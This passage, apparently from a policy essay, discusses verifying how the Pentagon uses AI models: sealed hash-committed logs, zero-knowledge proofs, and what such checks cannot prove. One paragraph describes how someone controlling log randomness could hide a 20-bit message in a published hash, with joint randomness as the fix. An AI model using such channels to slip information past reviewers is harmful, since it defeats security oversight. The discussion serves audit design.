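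An agency could use the same approach for its AI logs, committing to the whole year's log and opening one unit's records at a time, perhaps after an operation had ended. It could also prove a statement about records it never opened, for example that every request marked as concerning an American has a judge's approval attached. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes this type of proof for government access to encrypted data, and its version is meant to work even when the rules are secret. Such a proof would suit Turner's profiling standard quite well because that standard depends on a judge's approval.

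The comparison with warhead inspections has limits. An inspector can compare a warhead with one known to be genuine, but there is no standard lawful request to compare other requests with. A zero-knowledge proof needs a precise statement, and "this was not mass surveillance" is much less precise than "these two objects are identical". Warheads are scarce and hard to make, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Countries accept inspections because they want to inspect each other, but the Pentagon has much less to gain from letting a supplier check on it.

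### What would remain unproved

None of these methods can prove that an agency has no unlogged copy of a model. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the uses that an operator declares and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Their methods for finding undeclared uses rely on detecting thousands of chips running for months, but using a finished model takes far less hardware. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on four chips, and a secret facility could easily hide a single server. If the developer encrypts the weights, the agency would have to break that protection before it could run an unlogged copy, but it could simply download another copy of an open-weight model such as Gemma.

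A sealed log also can't prove that a stated purpose is true. If an analyst writes "supply planning" and then looks for protesters, the log preserves the false reason. The seal does stop the analyst from substituting a better reason once an audit begins, but the auditor still needs evidence from outside the log. Cankaya regards the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and this is the violation at issue in the Pentagon's contracts.

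The government might not let even a hash leave the network. Security staff normally review whatever leaves a classified system, but a hash looks like random noise, so they can't tell by reading it whether it contains an encrypted secret. They could recalculate it from the log to check that it was genuine. Even then, a spy who controlled the random numbers in the log could send out a very short message by trying about a million of them until the top hash began with a chosen pattern of 20 bits. Drawing the random numbers jointly would prevent this. The timing and number of hashes could also reveal a surge in activity, unless the agency released one every day regardless of activity.

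The top hash might not have to leave classified settings. An officer could carry it to a separate secret system run by the inspector general, or to the secure rooms that congressional committees use. This would avoid most of the security objections, but the developer and the public would have to take the inspector general's word that the hashes matched. Physical inspection would be harder to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because inspectors might otherwise see secrets unrelated to AI. Inspecting the Pentagon's classified AI would unavoidably carry that risk.

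Nobody has publicly reported trying any of these designs on a classified system. Schnabl and colleagues used a commercial Amazon server, and Shiina and colleagues used Microsoft's ordinary cloud. Baker and colleagues mention the nearest thing to a government trial in the literature, a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used trusted hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot tested a model's safety and did not check how a customer used it. The Pentagon could try a sealed log on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, without sending anything out of a classified network.
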